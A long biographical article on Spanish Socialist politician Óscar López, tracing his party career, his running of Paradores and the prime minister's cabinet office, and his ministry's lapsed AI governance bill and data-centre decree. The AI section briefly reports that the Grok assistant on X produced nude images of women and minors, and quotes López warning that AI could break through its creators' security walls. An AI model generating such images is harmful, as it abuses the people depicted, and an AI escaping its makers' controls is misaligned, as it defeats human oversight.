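# Óscar López: from PSOE politics to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation

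## How did Óscar López rise in the PSOE, and what did he do as its leader in Castilla y León?

Óscar López Águeda, born in Madrid in 1973, is a politician in the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE), Spain's main centre-left party. As of 6 December 2026, he is Minister for Digital Transformation and Civil Service, a post he has held since September 2024 and which covers Spain's AI policy. He is also secretary-general of the PSOE's federation in the Madrid region, the PSOE-M, and its candidate for the regional presidency, as Europa Press reported in *Óscar López reconoce que ganar Madrid es "muy difícil"* (2026). He will soon lose the ministry because the People's Party (PP), the main centre-right party, and Vox, further to the right, won a joint majority in the general election of 29 November 2026. Until a new government takes over, he serves in an acting government with limited powers.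 He will then have to fight the Madrid contest without the public platform of a cabinet seat, a handicap Europa Press noted in *Óscar López y Mónica García pierden el altavoz Consejo de Ministros* (2026).

### The party, the regions and the Senate

Spain has 17 autonomous communities, self-governing regions that each have a parliament and a president. López made his name in Castilla y León, a large, thinly populated region north and west of Madrid. Its parliament, the Cortes, legislates on matters the state has devolved and can vote confidence in a regional president or withdraw it, according to *2007 Castilian-Leonese regional election*. The regional government is called the Junta.

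The PSOE is also organised by community. Each has its own Socialist federation, with a secretary-general, an executive and a congress. Above the federations is the national leadership, usually called "Ferraz" after its headquarters in Calle Ferraz, Madrid. The national secretary-general leads the party. The secretary of organisation manages its internal operations, including the local branches and candidate lists, and so handles most disputes between Ferraz and the federations.

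For most of López's early career, delegates at a party congress chose the secretary-general. In July 2014, Pedro Sánchez became the first whom the members elected directly, according to the leadership biographies that the PSOE (2024) published for its 41st congress. Delegates still have a role. Under the PSOE's *Bases de convocatoria* (2024), the rules for that congress, members voted for the leader and chose the delegations in separate processes, and amendments to the party's programme and statutes followed another procedure.

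López has worked for both the PSOE's Castilla y León federation and the national party. How federal the party is in practice is debatable. In 2024 the federation called primaries for its own leadership, with 81% of its regional committee voting in favour, but the party's national leadership suspended them. Luis Tudanca, who led the federation at the time, insisted that the call had followed the statutes, was identical to the one for the previous round of congresses, and used the same time limits the party had set for its own federal congress. Tudanca (2024), in *Comunicado Luis Tudanca*, wrote that he would obey the decision although he disagreed with it.

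Voters elect most members of the Senate, the upper house of the national parliament, directly by province. The regional parliaments appoint the rest under article 69.5 of the Constitution, with one senator for each community and another for every million inhabitants, which gives Castilla y León three. López has only ever been a regionally appointed senator, from July 2011 and again from September 2014. The government's official biography, La Moncloa's *Óscar López Águeda*, wrongly dates the later appointment to 2015. The regional parliament's bulletin, the Cortes de Castilla y León's *Designación por el Pleno de D. Óscar López Águeda como Senador* (2014), gives the date as 10 September 2014.

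### From the European Parliament to a seat for Segovia

López earned a degree in political science at the Complutense University of Madrid, specialising in public administration and international relations. He joined the PSOE in 1996 and advised the Socialists in the European Parliament from 1997 to 2000. According to the PSOE biographies, Sánchez was also an adviser there in 1998, and he advised the party's federal executive on economics between 2000 and 2004. By then López was working at Ferraz, the party's headquarters. The two men's jobs therefore overlapped twice before either sat in Congress, though this doesn't prove that they were allies.

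José Blanco brought López to Ferraz, the PSOE's headquarters. Blanco was secretary of organisation under José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, who became party leader in 2000 and prime minister in 2004. In September 2000 Blanco made López coordinator of the department for organisation and elections, where he stayed until June 2008. López became a full member of the party's executive in 2005. When he took over the department in February 2012, the newspaper Público headed its profile of him "El pupilo de Blanco" (Blanco's pupil).

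From 2004 he was also a deputy in Congress, the lower house, for the province of Segovia in Castilla y León. Segovia elects three deputies from closed party lists. In 2008, according to elEconomista, the PP won two of the seats with 53,399 votes, and the PSOE won the third, held by López, with 39,023.

In Congress, López focused on broadcasting. He was the Socialist spokesman on the committee overseeing RTVE, the public broadcaster. According to La Moncloa, he was also rapporteur for the laws that set up the RTVE corporation, managed the switch to digital terrestrial television and regulated the whole audiovisual sector. A rapporteur reviews a bill and its amendments before the chamber votes.

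He was also rapporteur on the reform of RTVE's financing, which became law in 2009 and was the part of his early record closest to his later ministerial brief. The law removed commercial advertising from public television and replaced the income partly with a levy on the companies that stood to gain: 3% of revenue for free-to-air commercial channels, 1.5% for pay television and 0.9% for telecoms operators. The rest came from a share of the fee for using the radio spectrum and a state contribution.

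### Leader in Castilla y León, 2008–2012

López succeeded Ángel Villalba as the PSOE's secretary-general in Castilla y León on 20 September 2008, giving up his national party posts to take the job. At the time, delegates to a regional congress chose the leader, so López started with an obvious advantage after eight years of dealing with the party's local organisations.

The job was unpromising. The PP had governed the region for twenty-one years, as a Socialist speaker pointed out to the Junta in the Cortes that month. *Castilla y León*, Tomás Quintana López's yearbook chapter on 2008, describes a year of institutional normality, with less friction between the two parties than before, largely because they had agreed on a reform of the region's statute of autonomy at the end of 2007. López also had no seat in the regional parliament. He remained a deputy in Madrid until June 2011, so for almost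 three years the Socialist group in the Cortes did the daily work of opposition without him in the chamber.

The Socialist group's proposals in his first weeks give a fair idea of the party's line, though they were not necessarily his own, and the group lacked the votes to pass them. On 6 October 2008 it asked for a committee of inquiry into irregularities in the licensing of solar power plants, after senior regional officials with links to companies in that business had resigned. The request failed by 44 votes to 33. A motion for a new law on local government finance failed the same day, 44 to 34. Later that month the group proposed a response to the housing slump: public management of building land, support for municipal housing plans, joint schemes with the provincial councils, and better information for people struggling with their mortgages. The PP called for a national pact instead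 and voted the motion down by 45 to 32. In November a seven-point motion on sustainable development and climate change failed, 43 to 32.

Regional financing was a more awkward subject because the PSOE was in power nationally. The Junta complained that Zapatero's financing plan gave too much weight to population and too little to distance and ageing, which make services expensive in a region of scattered villages. In November 2008 the PP tabled a motion to commit the Cortes to that position. The Socialists voted against it, arguing that the statute of autonomy already listed those factors, and lost by 43 to 33. Their vote left them open to the accusation of siding with the central government. The dispute grew worse with the recession. By 2011 the region faced repaying close to €2,000 million it had received because the central government had overestimated growth, and it was claiming another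 €724 million from the state before the Constitutional Court, according to *Castilla y León*, Quintana López's chapter on that year.

López stood for regional president on 22 May 2011 against the incumbent, the PP's Juan Vicente Herrera. Vote totals in this comparison with 2007 are rounded to the nearest thousand.

| | 2007 votes | 2007 share | 2007 seats | 2011 votes | 2011 share | 2011 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
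| PP | 749,000 | 49% | 48 | 740,000 | 52% | 53 |
| PSOE | 574,000 | 38% | 33 | 426,000 | 30% | 29 |
| Others | | | 2 | | | 2 |
| Total seats | | | 83 | | | 84 |

The PP won five more seats with slightly fewer votes because the Socialists lost roughly 148,000 votes, about a quarter of their total four years earlier. The Cortes de Castilla y León invested Herrera on 23 June by an absolute majority at the first vote, according to its *Otorgamiento de la confianza de la Cámara* (2011).

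Probably little of this was López's doing. In the municipal elections held across Spain on the same day, the PSOE fell by some seven points, from about 35% to about 28%, compared with eight points in Castilla y León. Quintana López observes that a PP victory was nothing new in the region, but that Spanish voters had never given any party as much power as they gave the PP in that year's regional, local and general elections combined. The PSOE also lost ground in Segovia in the general election of 20 November, when López was no longer the candidate there. It dropped to 24,711 votes, more than a third below 2008, while the PP lost a few votes and kept its two seats. On these figures, López can be faulted at most for doing nothing to soften the national swing.

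After the defeat he left Congress, took a seat in the Cortes and led the opposition to Herrera as spokesman of the Socialist group. Herrera's programme for the new term was austerity throughout the public sector, with education, health and social services protected. In February 2012, less than nine months after the election, López returned to the PSOE's national headquarters. He gave up his first Senate seat on 20 February, as the Cortes de Castilla y León's *Renuncia del Procurador D. Óscar López Águeda a su condición de Senador* (2012) records. He did not stand again for the regional leadership, and Julio Villarrubia replaced him on 14 April.

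### Secretary of organisation and the Ponferrada affair

López became the PSOE's secretary of organisation on 5 February 2012, despite having lost a regional election by more than twenty points. The party had lost almost everywhere, and Alfredo Pérez Rubalcaba, who won the national leadership that month by 22 delegates' votes over Carme Chacón, needed someone who knew how the divided party's organisation worked.

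The worst episode of his term began in his old federation, in Ponferrada, a former mining town in the province of León. In 2002 a court had convicted its PP mayor, Ismael Álvarez, of sexually harassing Nevenka Fernández, a councillor on his team. It was the first such conviction of a Spanish politician, according to *Ismael Álvarez (politician)*. The court fined him €2,165 and ordered him to pay €12,000 in compensation, and he resigned. Fernández could not find work and left the country. Álvarez returned to politics in 2010 with his own party, which won five council seats in 2011 and held the balance of power between the PP and the PSOE.

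In early March 2013 the local Socialists prepared a motion of no confidence to remove the PP mayor with the votes of Álvarez's party. Liz Cooper, in *The politics of sexual harassment in Spain*, describes a manifesto of 5 March in which senior Socialists from León, most of them women, warned that the PSOE must in no circumstances accept a decision that depended on the vote of a man convicted of sexual harassment. The local party went ahead three days later, on International Women's Day, and the Socialist Samuel Folgueral became mayor. Álvarez gave up his council seat the next day, as the deal required. The Socialists could therefore argue that the pact, though it had depended on his vote, had removed him from politics.

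Rubalcaba then admitted a mistake and made Folgueral choose between the mayor's office and his party membership. Folgueral stayed on as mayor and left the PSOE, along with five other Socialist councillors. The party lost its councillors and the pact survived, because in Spain a council seat belongs to the person elected, so the party could end their membership but not take their seats. Folgueral was still presiding over the council in December 2014, alongside a group of unattached councillors, according to the minutes in the Ayuntamiento de Ponferrada's *Acta de la sesión ordinaria del Pleno de la Corporación Municipal* (2014).

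López's own role is less clear. His department was responsible for local branches and their dealings, so he was at least answerable for the failure to stop the motion. Cooper blames "the leaders of the PSOE" for accepting Álvarez's vote, but she does not name López or establish who at Ferraz had approved the pact beforehand. Writing the following month, she found only a minimal reshuffle at headquarters and no resignations, nationally or locally. López kept his post for another sixteen months.

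The local party stayed divided for longer. In April 2013 its internal critics, represented by the former council spokesman Fernando de la Torre, tabled a motion against the branch executive for backing how the pact was made, as M. Caboalles reported on a newspaper page headed *Daniel de Luis afirma que una dieta sana reduce el consumo* (2013). Fernández, whose case lay behind the affair, returned to the town in June 2026 for a public tribute, accompanied by a minister of the Socialist-led government, as Ara reported in *Nevenka Fernández returns to Ponferrada 25 years later* (2026).

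Rubalcaba's leadership ended before López could carry out the party's main organisational promise, an open primary planned for November 2014 in which any citizen could help choose the candidate for prime minister. On 26 May, the day after a poor result in the European elections, Rubalcaba announced that he would step down and called an extraordinary congress, as the consultancy LLYC (2014) recounts. Sánchez won the members' vote in July, and César Luena replaced López on 27 July.

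López also had opponents in Castilla y León. Avilared quoted one of them, a Socialist who wanted Villarrubia back as regional leader, on the results of a members' vote there. The critic said that López had "lost the congress", that the members did not support him, and that party machines no longer counted in the new PSOE. López had spent most of his working life in the party machine, and he still had his seat in the regional parliament.

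## How did he return to the centre of power under Pedro Sánchez?

López soon returned to Madrid through his regional seat. According to the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes de Castilla y León's *Designación de Senadores* (2014), he became a senator again six weeks after losing the organisation post, replacing Ibán García del Blanco, a fellow Socialist who had resigned. His first term in the Senate had lasted seven months.

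The second lasted almost four years. The 2015 date in the government's biography is that of a renewal. After the regional election of May 2015, the new Cortes chose its three senators, and on 20 July it reappointed López alongside two from the PP, as the same bulletin's *Designación de Senadores* (2015) records.

López became spokesman and leader of the Socialist group in the Senate on 22 June 2015, eleven months into Sánchez's leadership of the party. The next day's order paper, in the Diario de Sesiones del Senado (2015), lists his question to the prime minister, the PP's Mariano Rajoy, on whether Rajoy still thought that his problem was the media. The PP had a majority in the chamber, so López could ask questions but not win votes, as in Valladolid, the regional capital. On 27 September 2016 he spoke for the group on a PP motion that passed by 142 votes to 77, with 25 abstentions, according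 to the Diario de Sesiones del Senado (2016).

### The break with Sánchez

The PSOE's leadership collapsed the day after that debate. Two general elections in six months had not produced a new government, and Sánchez refused to let Rajoy stay in office. The party's regional leaders, led by Susana Díaz of Andalusia, wanted Sánchez out, and on 28 September their allies on the national executive resigned together to force him to go. Sánchez proposed an extraordinary congress so that members could decide on his leadership and on the party's line towards Rajoy. On 1 October the federal committee, the party's governing body between congresses, rejected the proposal by 132 votes to 107, and he stepped down. A steering committee took over. At the end of the month most Socialist deputies abstained, and Rajoy began a new term.

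López had been a close friend of Sánchez but accepted his removal as leader. There is no good evidence that López took part in the revolt. As a senator, he had no vote on Rajoy's investiture, which only Congress decides. The change of leadership did not help him. On 10 October, nine days after Sánchez fell, Vicente Álvarez Areces replaced López as Senate spokesman. Areces was a former president of Asturias, and the region's president at the time, Javier Fernández, was now running the steering committee.

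In the party's May 2017 leadership election, Sánchez stood again, against Díaz and Patxi López, a former president of the Basque Country who is no relation to Óscar López. Óscar López backed Patxi López, who was closer to Sánchez than to Díaz on the issue that had split the party. When Patxi López entered the race in January, he called it a "mistake" to have let Rajoy stay in power and promised a hard line against the government, according to Atlantic Sentinel's *Support for Rajoy Divides Socialist Party Leaders in Spain* (2017). A Socialist who disliked the abstention but did not want Sánchez back could therefore vote for Patxi López.

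Sánchez won on 21 May with more than 74,000 votes (50.2%), against some 59,000 for Díaz and just over 14,000 for Patxi López, according to Sampol. He came first in every autonomous community except Andalusia and the Basque Country, so he also won Óscar López's old federation.

No single event marks the reconciliation between Sánchez and Óscar López. Sánchez soon brought Patxi López onto the party's new executive, which suggests that Patxi López's supporters could still advance. Óscar López became the Socialists' foreign affairs spokesman in the Senate, a post he held in 2017 and 2018 and a clear step down from leading the group. In June 2018, Sánchez ousted Rajoy through a motion of no confidence and became prime minister. The following month, Óscar López took charge of a state company.

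López was still a critic of Sánchez that same year, according to his opponents. In September 2024 the PP deputy Javier Merino reminded him in Congress of a "famous phrase" from 2018, that Sánchez "is leading us to disaster", as the Partido Popular (2024) reported in its own summary of the exchange. Merino was trying to embarrass a new minister six years after the alleged remark, so the quotation needs better support. López's vote for another candidate is better established, and it shows that he had not always been loyal to Sánchez.

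### Running the state hotels

López was chairman and chief executive of Paradores de Turismo from July 2018 to July 2021. The state-owned company had 97 hotels in Spain in 2020, many of them in castles, palaces and former convents. He resigned from the Senate on 24 July 2018, according to the *Designación de Senadores* (2018) in the regional bulletin. El Mirón de Soria's *Cinco candidatos para sustituir al senador socialista Óscar López* reported that five local Socialists, each from a different province, applied for the vacancy.

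The appointment was easy to see as a political reward. Paradores' *Memoria de sostenibilidad 2019* (2020) explains that, under the company's statutes, the board elects the chairman on the proposal of the minister responsible for tourism. Since the state owns the shares, the government decides. In his letter introducing the report, López described all Spaniards as the company's shareholders, for whom its staff tried to improve every day. This was a fair description of a public company's purpose, but it did not explain why a party organiser should run one. López had no background in hotels, and the only business in his official biography is Ideorama, a small web design firm that he founded and ran. He was hardly an exception, since his successor, Pedro Saura, was also a Socialist politician.

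The results are a better test. The table gives the company's profit or loss after tax, from Ministerio de Hacienda's *Resultados despues de impuestos*.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result, € million | 4.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 10.6 | −63.9 | 3.0 |

Paradores was profitable when López took over, but its profits fell well before the pandemic. Profit in 2019 was about 40% lower than in 2017, on turnover of €260.6 million. One cause was a cut in the working week from 40 to 37.5 hours, for which the company set aside around €5 million in 2019, according to its *Programa de Actuación Plurianual 2021-2023* (2020). This is slightly more than the whole fall in profit between 2018 and 2019. Because the shorter week benefited staff, whether the expense counts against López depends on what one wants from a public employer.

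The pandemic closed every hotel in the network for the first time in its history. The company had no revenue from 15 March to 24 June 2020 and put the loss from the closure alone at €40.1 million. In July the board approved a survival plan to postpone major refurbishments, ask the state for €30 million in new capital by the end of the year, and take out a €10 million loan in late 2021. The state had already cut the fee Paradores pays to occupy its buildings from about €3.5 million in 2019 to €1 million for 2020, rising to €3 million by 2022.

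The board expected to lose €73.6 million in 2020 on revenue of €140.2 million. Revenue was only €128.8 million, but the loss was €63.9 million, according to Paradores' *Memoria de sostenibilidad 2020*, so the company must have spent considerably less than planned. Spanish guests partly made up for the drop in foreign visitors, and their share of customers rose from 65% to about 85%. The plan had forecast another loss of €19.7 million in 2021 and no profit until 2023, but Paradores made a profit of €3 million in 2021. López can claim some of the credit, but he left halfway through that year, and the recovery owed a good deal to people travelling again.

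In his tribute, Saura thanked López for making sustainability central to Paradores' strategy. From the start of 2019 the company bought only renewable electricity, and it removed single-use plastic from its rooms. The government was evidently satisfied too, since the tourism ministry kept López on in February 2020, after Sánchez had formed a new coalition, according to Mincotur.

### Director of the cabinet office

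On 13 July 2021 the king signed López's appointment as director of the prime minister's cabinet office, on Sánchez's proposal (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Real Decreto 540/2021, de 13 de julio*, 2021). The director is the prime minister's most senior political appointee on staff and principal adviser, but has no executive authority, as the reference article *Moncloa Chief of Staff* explains. Unlike ministers, who sign orders and answer for them in parliament, a cabinet director works through the prime minister, which makes the influence of any holder of the post hard to trace.

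López replaced Iván Redondo, a political consultant who had worked for PP politicians before he joined Sánchez. Redondo's departure was the main surprise of a reshuffle in which seven ministers lost their posts, including the deputy prime minister, Carmen Calvo, and José Luis Ábalos, who also ran the PSOE's organisation. People close to the government gave conflicting explanations. Some said Redondo had overreached by asking for a ministry, and others said he was removed because of the left's defeat in the Madrid regional election that May. Redondo implied in a farewell letter that he had chosen to leave. Most of those who contradicted him did so anonymously, and several had been his rivals.

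The political reasoning is clearer. Kreab (2021), a consultancy, read the change as "an explicit nod to Ferraz", the party's headquarters. On its account, leading figures there had gradually persuaded Sánchez that he needed better relations with his party, both to hold it together for the remaining thirty months of the parliament and to prepare it for the Andalusian, local, regional and general elections ahead. López had coordinated that kind of work for eight years and led it for two more. La Marea's *7 preguntas para el nuevo gabinete de Pedro Sánchez* (2021) likewise described Sánchez as planning for re-election and bringing back old party figures such as López now that the divisions from the 2017 contest had healed.

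López was one of several former opponents whom Sánchez took back. Isabel Rodríguez and Pilar Alegría, who had both supported Díaz in 2017, became ministers in the same reshuffle. Antonio Hernando, the former Socialist spokesman in Congress, had defended the abstention that let Rajoy govern and later became López's deputy at the cabinet office. In *Óscar López, new Minister of Digital Transformation and the Civil Service*, Ayllon (2024) mentions the "distancing" between López and Sánchez and the return that followed, but explains neither. The simplest explanation is that Sánchez was by then secure enough in the party to forgive people who were useful to him.

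Redondo had gathered a great deal of power and clashed with both Calvo and Félix Bolaños, a senior Moncloa official. In 2021 Bolaños became minister for the presidency, responsible for coordinating the government's business, while López took charge of the prime minister's political staff. Both were long-standing party members, and observers expected them to get on. This arrangement gave López a narrower job and a lower public profile than Redondo. López's way of working is harder to document than his appointment. Accounts of his private influence on Sánchez come largely from anonymous sources and are weak evidence for crediting him with particular decisions.

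The first of the elections that Kreab listed went badly for the PSOE. The PP won an absolute majority in Andalusia in June 2022, and in the local and regional elections of 28 May 2023 the PSOE lost most of the regional governments it was defending. The next morning Sánchez called a general election for 23 July, months before it was due. Under article 115 of the Constitution, a prime minister proposes a dissolution on his "exclusive responsibility" after the cabinet has discussed it, so the decision was formally Sánchez's alone. He very likely consulted López, his chief adviser. But only the people present can know whether López suggested the early election, supported it or had doubts about it, and they all had reasons to claim some of the credit once the gamble had succeeded.

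The PP came first in the election, but it and Vox together fell six seats short of a majority, and in November Congress re-elected Sánchez with the votes of Catalan and Basque parties, including supporters of independence. The alliance was awkward for López, who had written a book, *Del 15M al Procés*, on Spanish politics from the street protests of 2011 to the Catalan independence drive. According to the PP, he argued in it that the independence movement and the demand for self-determination were historic errors. Merino told him in 2024 that he was "a minister thanks to the independence movement". The jibe was partisan but had some force, because the government depended on the votes of pro-independence parties.

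López won a seat in Congress for Madrid in July 2023, twelve years after he had given up the one for Segovia. He took it up on 17 August and left it on 6 December, three weeks after Sánchez's re-election, and remained director of the cabinet office throughout. The seat would have kept him in national politics if the Socialists had lost power. Once they had stayed in power, he went back to working only for the prime minister.

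He stayed for another nine months. In March 2024 one of his aides exchanged messages with Juan Lobato, then leader of the PSOE-M, that became very important in Madrid by the end of the year. In early September Sánchez made López a minister and gave the cabinet office to Diego Rubio (La Moncloa, 2024). Rubio had been in charge of public policy, European affairs and strategic foresight on the prime minister's staff, whereas López had come from the party.

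## What has he done as minister, and what does he say about AI?

López took over the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Civil Service on 6 September 2024, the day the official gazette published his appointment. He replaced José Luis Escrivá, whom Sánchez had made governor of the Bank of Spain. At the handover, López called the ministry important "for the country, for the President of the Government" and for Sánchez's political project, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Óscar López receives the Digital Transformation and Public Service portfolio* (2024).

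Escrivá is an economist who had worked in central banking and run Spain's independent fiscal watchdog. López had taught public communication and debating at two universities and appeared on radio and television as a political analyst. Apart from his broadcasting laws and his small web design firm, he had no background in technology. This mattered less because the European Union had already settled the main rules on AI. The minister mainly had to get a national law through a Congress in which the government had no majority, and a party manager was a reasonable choice for that.

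The ministry has separate departments for digitalisation and AI, for telecommunications and for the civil service. It drafts Spain's AI legislation and oversees AESIA, the state agency that supervises AI. Several matters that critics raise with López are partly or wholly outside his control. The Ministry for Ecological Transition handles the electricity supply of data centres, the Ministry of Culture handles copyright, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots.

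### The AI governance bill

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour to refuse them loans. It sets strict conditions for "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment and education, and it requires companies to be open about chatbots and synthetic media. The Act applies in Spain without a national law, but each member state must name its supervisors and set penalties. Spain needs a measure with the force of a statute to do this, as the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026) explains.

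López presented the first draft of the AI governance bill on 11 March 2025. The duty to label AI-generated content drew the most attention. That duty comes from Article 50 of the EU AI Act, and the bill added the Spanish penalties. Companies that supply AI systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that others can detect their origin. Organisations that use the systems must tell the public when images, audio or video are deepfakes (convincing imitations of real people or events). They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The notice must be clear and appear no later than the first exposure to the content, according to a ministry statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Spain to Fine Companies $38.2 Million for Unlabeled AI-Generated Images* (2025).

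López had a political reason to stress deepfakes, because that week the PP had published an AI-generated video for International Women's Day showing a fake Sánchez and a fake José Luis Ábalos with a catalogue of women. Crónica Económica took López's remark that the subject was "topical" as a clear reference to the video. López told reporters that anyone could be a victim of impersonation, and that AI could help research into Alzheimer's disease but also spread hoaxes and attack democracy. The bill might have made little difference to such a video, since the EU AI Act requires only an unobtrusive notice on obvious satire.

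The official text, the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), sets four maximum fines. For companies, the limit is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small firms it can be the lower of the two.

| Offence | Fixed maximum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | €35 million | 7% |
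| Failure to report a serious incident with a high-risk system | €15 million | 3% |
| Serious offences, including unlabelled AI content | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Minor offences, such as giving an authority incomplete information | €500,000 | 0.5% |

Press reports, including headlines in PetaPixel and The News (*Firms face €35m fines in Spain for failing to label AI content*), tied the top fine in the 2025 draft to the wrong offence. Under the text that went to Congress, a company that failed to label a deepfake risked a fine of at most €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover. Spain could have set a higher limit, since the EU AI Act allows up to €15 million or 3% for the same offence. Public bodies would have faced only warnings and orders to correct the problem.

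Under the bill, AESIA would have been the default supervisor. The data-protection agency would have covered border control and biometric identification, and the judiciary's governing council would have covered AI in the courts. La Moncloa's slides on the bill show that existing regulators would have kept their own fields, such as finance for the Bank of Spain. Anyone could have complained to AESIA, which would have had ten working days to pass the complaint to the right authority. A case over a serious offence could then have taken up to eighteen months.

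This design was weakest on elections. According to the bill's preamble, European law requires especially independent supervisors for AI used in justice and democratic processes. Yet a final provision gave oversight of election systems to AESIA, an agency attached to a ministry under a party politician. The bill also gave AESIA six months to change its legal form, which might have eased the problem. The data-protection authority also had concerns about the bill and warned that "society must be vigilant", according to ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026).

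One part of the bill went beyond the EU AI Act and involved both of López's responsibilities as minister, digital transformation and the civil service. It would have required each state body to appoint an AI delegate and the state to keep an inventory of the AI systems it used in administrative procedures. The exceptions were broad, covering defence, cybersecurity and systems for detecting fraud in benefits and contributions, although people wrongly suspected of benefit fraud have an especially strong interest in knowing that an algorithm was involved.

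### How the bill lapsed

The bill reached Congress late. In March 2025 the government chose an urgent procedure for it, as esmartcity.es (2025) reported, and gave the public until 26 March to comment. The cabinet did not approve the final text until 26 May 2026, more than fourteen months after the first draft. On 8 June the governing board of Congress sent it to the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation, with a deadline of 30 June for amendments. On 5 October Sánchez called the general election, and parliament was dissolved the next day. The bill lapsed as a result, as González Senosiain pointed out in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (2026). More than 300 other initiatives also lapsed, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026).

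The government was therefore responsible for most of the delay. Congress had the bill for less than four months, partly over the summer. Spain was also behind the European timetable, under which fines for prohibited practices were due to start on 2 August 2025, ten months before Congress received the text.

The bill might have failed even with more time. It was an organic law, which the Constitution requires for matters such as fundamental rights, and so needed an absolute majority in Congress, or 176 votes. Three days before Sánchez announced the election, the PP, Vox and the Catalan party Junts had voted together to defeat two of the government's housing decrees. López would have needed the support of either Junts or the PP, and there is little sign that he had secured it.

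Companies in Spain still have to obey the EU AI Act, including its labelling rules as they take effect, but Spain lacks its own list of offences and fines to enforce them. This gap also affects the ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, which López's government proposed with French support and the EU agreed to on 7 May 2026. The agreement came after Grok, the assistant on the social network X, had produced nude images of women and minors. The Spanish bill listed only the eight older prohibitions, so Congress would have had to add the new one before anyone could be fined under it.

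### His views on AI

López usually argues that regulation and innovation support each other. When he presented the final bill in Madrid on 26 May 2026, he called Spain the best example that the two do not compete, and a world leader in developing, adopting and regulating AI. He cited studies by Stanford University and Microsoft, and called the debate over the law "civilisational". On 14 September he said that "there is no need to fear innovation" and that Spain was "very well positioned" on regulation, according to El Plural's *Óscar López pone límites a la IA pero pide no tenerle miedo* (2026). Sánchez, the prime minister, was less confident a week later. He said that Spain seemed to be arriving "a little late" when he presented the government's IA360 plan, González Senosiain reports.

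López's claim that Spain leads in regulation is weak. The rules are European, and his AI bill, according to its preamble, added no requirements to them. Spain did start early, but the statutes of AESIA and a testing scheme for AI companies both date from 2023, before López became minister. On 8 October 2026 he again called Spain a pioneer in regulating AI and data centres, according to Economía Digital's *El Gobierno quiere aprobar antes del 29-N el decreto* (2026). By then his AI bill had lapsed, and the cabinet had not yet approved the data-centre decree.

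In a lecture at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) in Mexico City in early September 2026, López said AI was close to being "more coveted and decisive than oil". He described its concentration in a few countries and companies as an alarming threat to the digital and democratic sovereignty of states. The Objective's *Óscar López defiende una «tercera vía digital» entre Europa e Iberoamérica* (2026) reports that he also called for a "third digital way" between Europe and Latin America during the visit.

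The oil comparison helps to explain why he talks so much about sovereignty, because a country without its own supply depends on those that have it. A third way is difficult for the same reason. Spain has ALIA, a public AI model in Spanish, but a language model alone does not free a country from foreign chips and cloud companies. Shared languages give Spain and Latin America a practical reason to cooperate, and López's programme for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Spain and Costa Rica had promoted, included an event on multilingualism and open language models. At the dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, he was also due to address the plenary and attend a Spanish-sponsored event on protecting minors from generative AI, according to Notimerica's *Óscar López participa en el primer Diálogo Global de la ONU* (2026). The risks to minors on the agenda were manipulation,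 harmful content, exploitation through deepfakes and targeting by algorithms.

López warns most often about disinformation, harm to children and the power of large technology companies. He mentions loss of control over advanced AI only in passing. In Mexico he asked who or what would be at the centre of the AI universe, and offered several possibilities: two great powers, "technofascism", four or five "tech oligarchs", or "a wild and autonomous artificial intelligence". Sustaita (2026) reported in *Ve ministro español reto de soberanía digital ante la IA* that he also said AI could break through its creators' security walls, and recalled Bill Gates's warnings that it could be destructive if nobody governed it.

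These remarks show that López knows of the concern, but they are too brief to count as a position. He did not explain how an AI system might escape human control or what a government should do to prevent it. His remedy, a "sovereign, trustworthy" AI, mainly concerns who owns the technology, and a publicly owned system could also behave in ways its makers did not intend. His bill did not deal with the problem either. The human supervision it promised concerned decisions that affect people's rights, and the bill left out the most capable general-purpose models because overseeing them is the Commission's job.

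### Funding, the gigafactory and the chip plant

Europa Press' *El Gobierno reparte 180 millones para acelerar la implantación de la IA* (2026) reports that López announced €180 million on 31 August 2026 to speed up the use of AI in companies. The announcement came three months before the election, which is too short a time to judge the funding by its results. The useful measure will be how many firms change the way they work, which the size of the fund does not show.

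The bid for an EU AI gigafactory is more ambitious. The EU wants a handful of these sites, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, so that European companies can train large models without renting American computers. Spain already has two of the smaller "AI factories", and in May López listed the gigafactory project among the country's strengths. By the end of August he was treating it as settled, according to El Español's *A Óscar López le "sobra ambición digital"* (2026). That was premature, and the gigafactory should not count as one of his achievements until the EU confirms a Spanish site.

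El Español contrasted López's confidence with a list of failures. It said the government was by then avoiding Sánchez's earlier promise to bring a chip factory to Spain and had not made clear how it was using European funds, while the technology industry was pleading to be heard. López replied in Santander that Spain had plenty of digital ambition, which hardly addressed the complaints about delivery and consultation.

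### The data-centre decree

The government had expected to approve its decree on data centres in October 2026. On 8 October it promised to do so "shortly" and before the 29 November election. The cabinet approved the decree on 20 November. López had helped announce it, but the Ministry for Ecological Transition, under Sara Aagesen, was its main author.

Its most contested rule requires centres of more than 10 megawatts to match their electricity use with renewable power hour by hour, according to Qué!'s *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). Many companies instead match their use over a whole year, so surplus solar power bought at midday in June can offset consumption on a winter night. Under hourly matching, a centre that runs day and night needs wind power, storage or another renewable source after dark, which is cleaner but considerably more expensive.

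The government justified the decree by the scale of demand. Aagesen said that projects with 15 gigawatts of capacity already had permits and another 20 gigawatts were waiting, as Público's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) reported. The total of 35 gigawatts is not far below Spain's peak electricity demand of roughly 40, although developers will probably never build much of it. The government estimated that the decree would avoid a €5 billion increase in electricity bills, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026).

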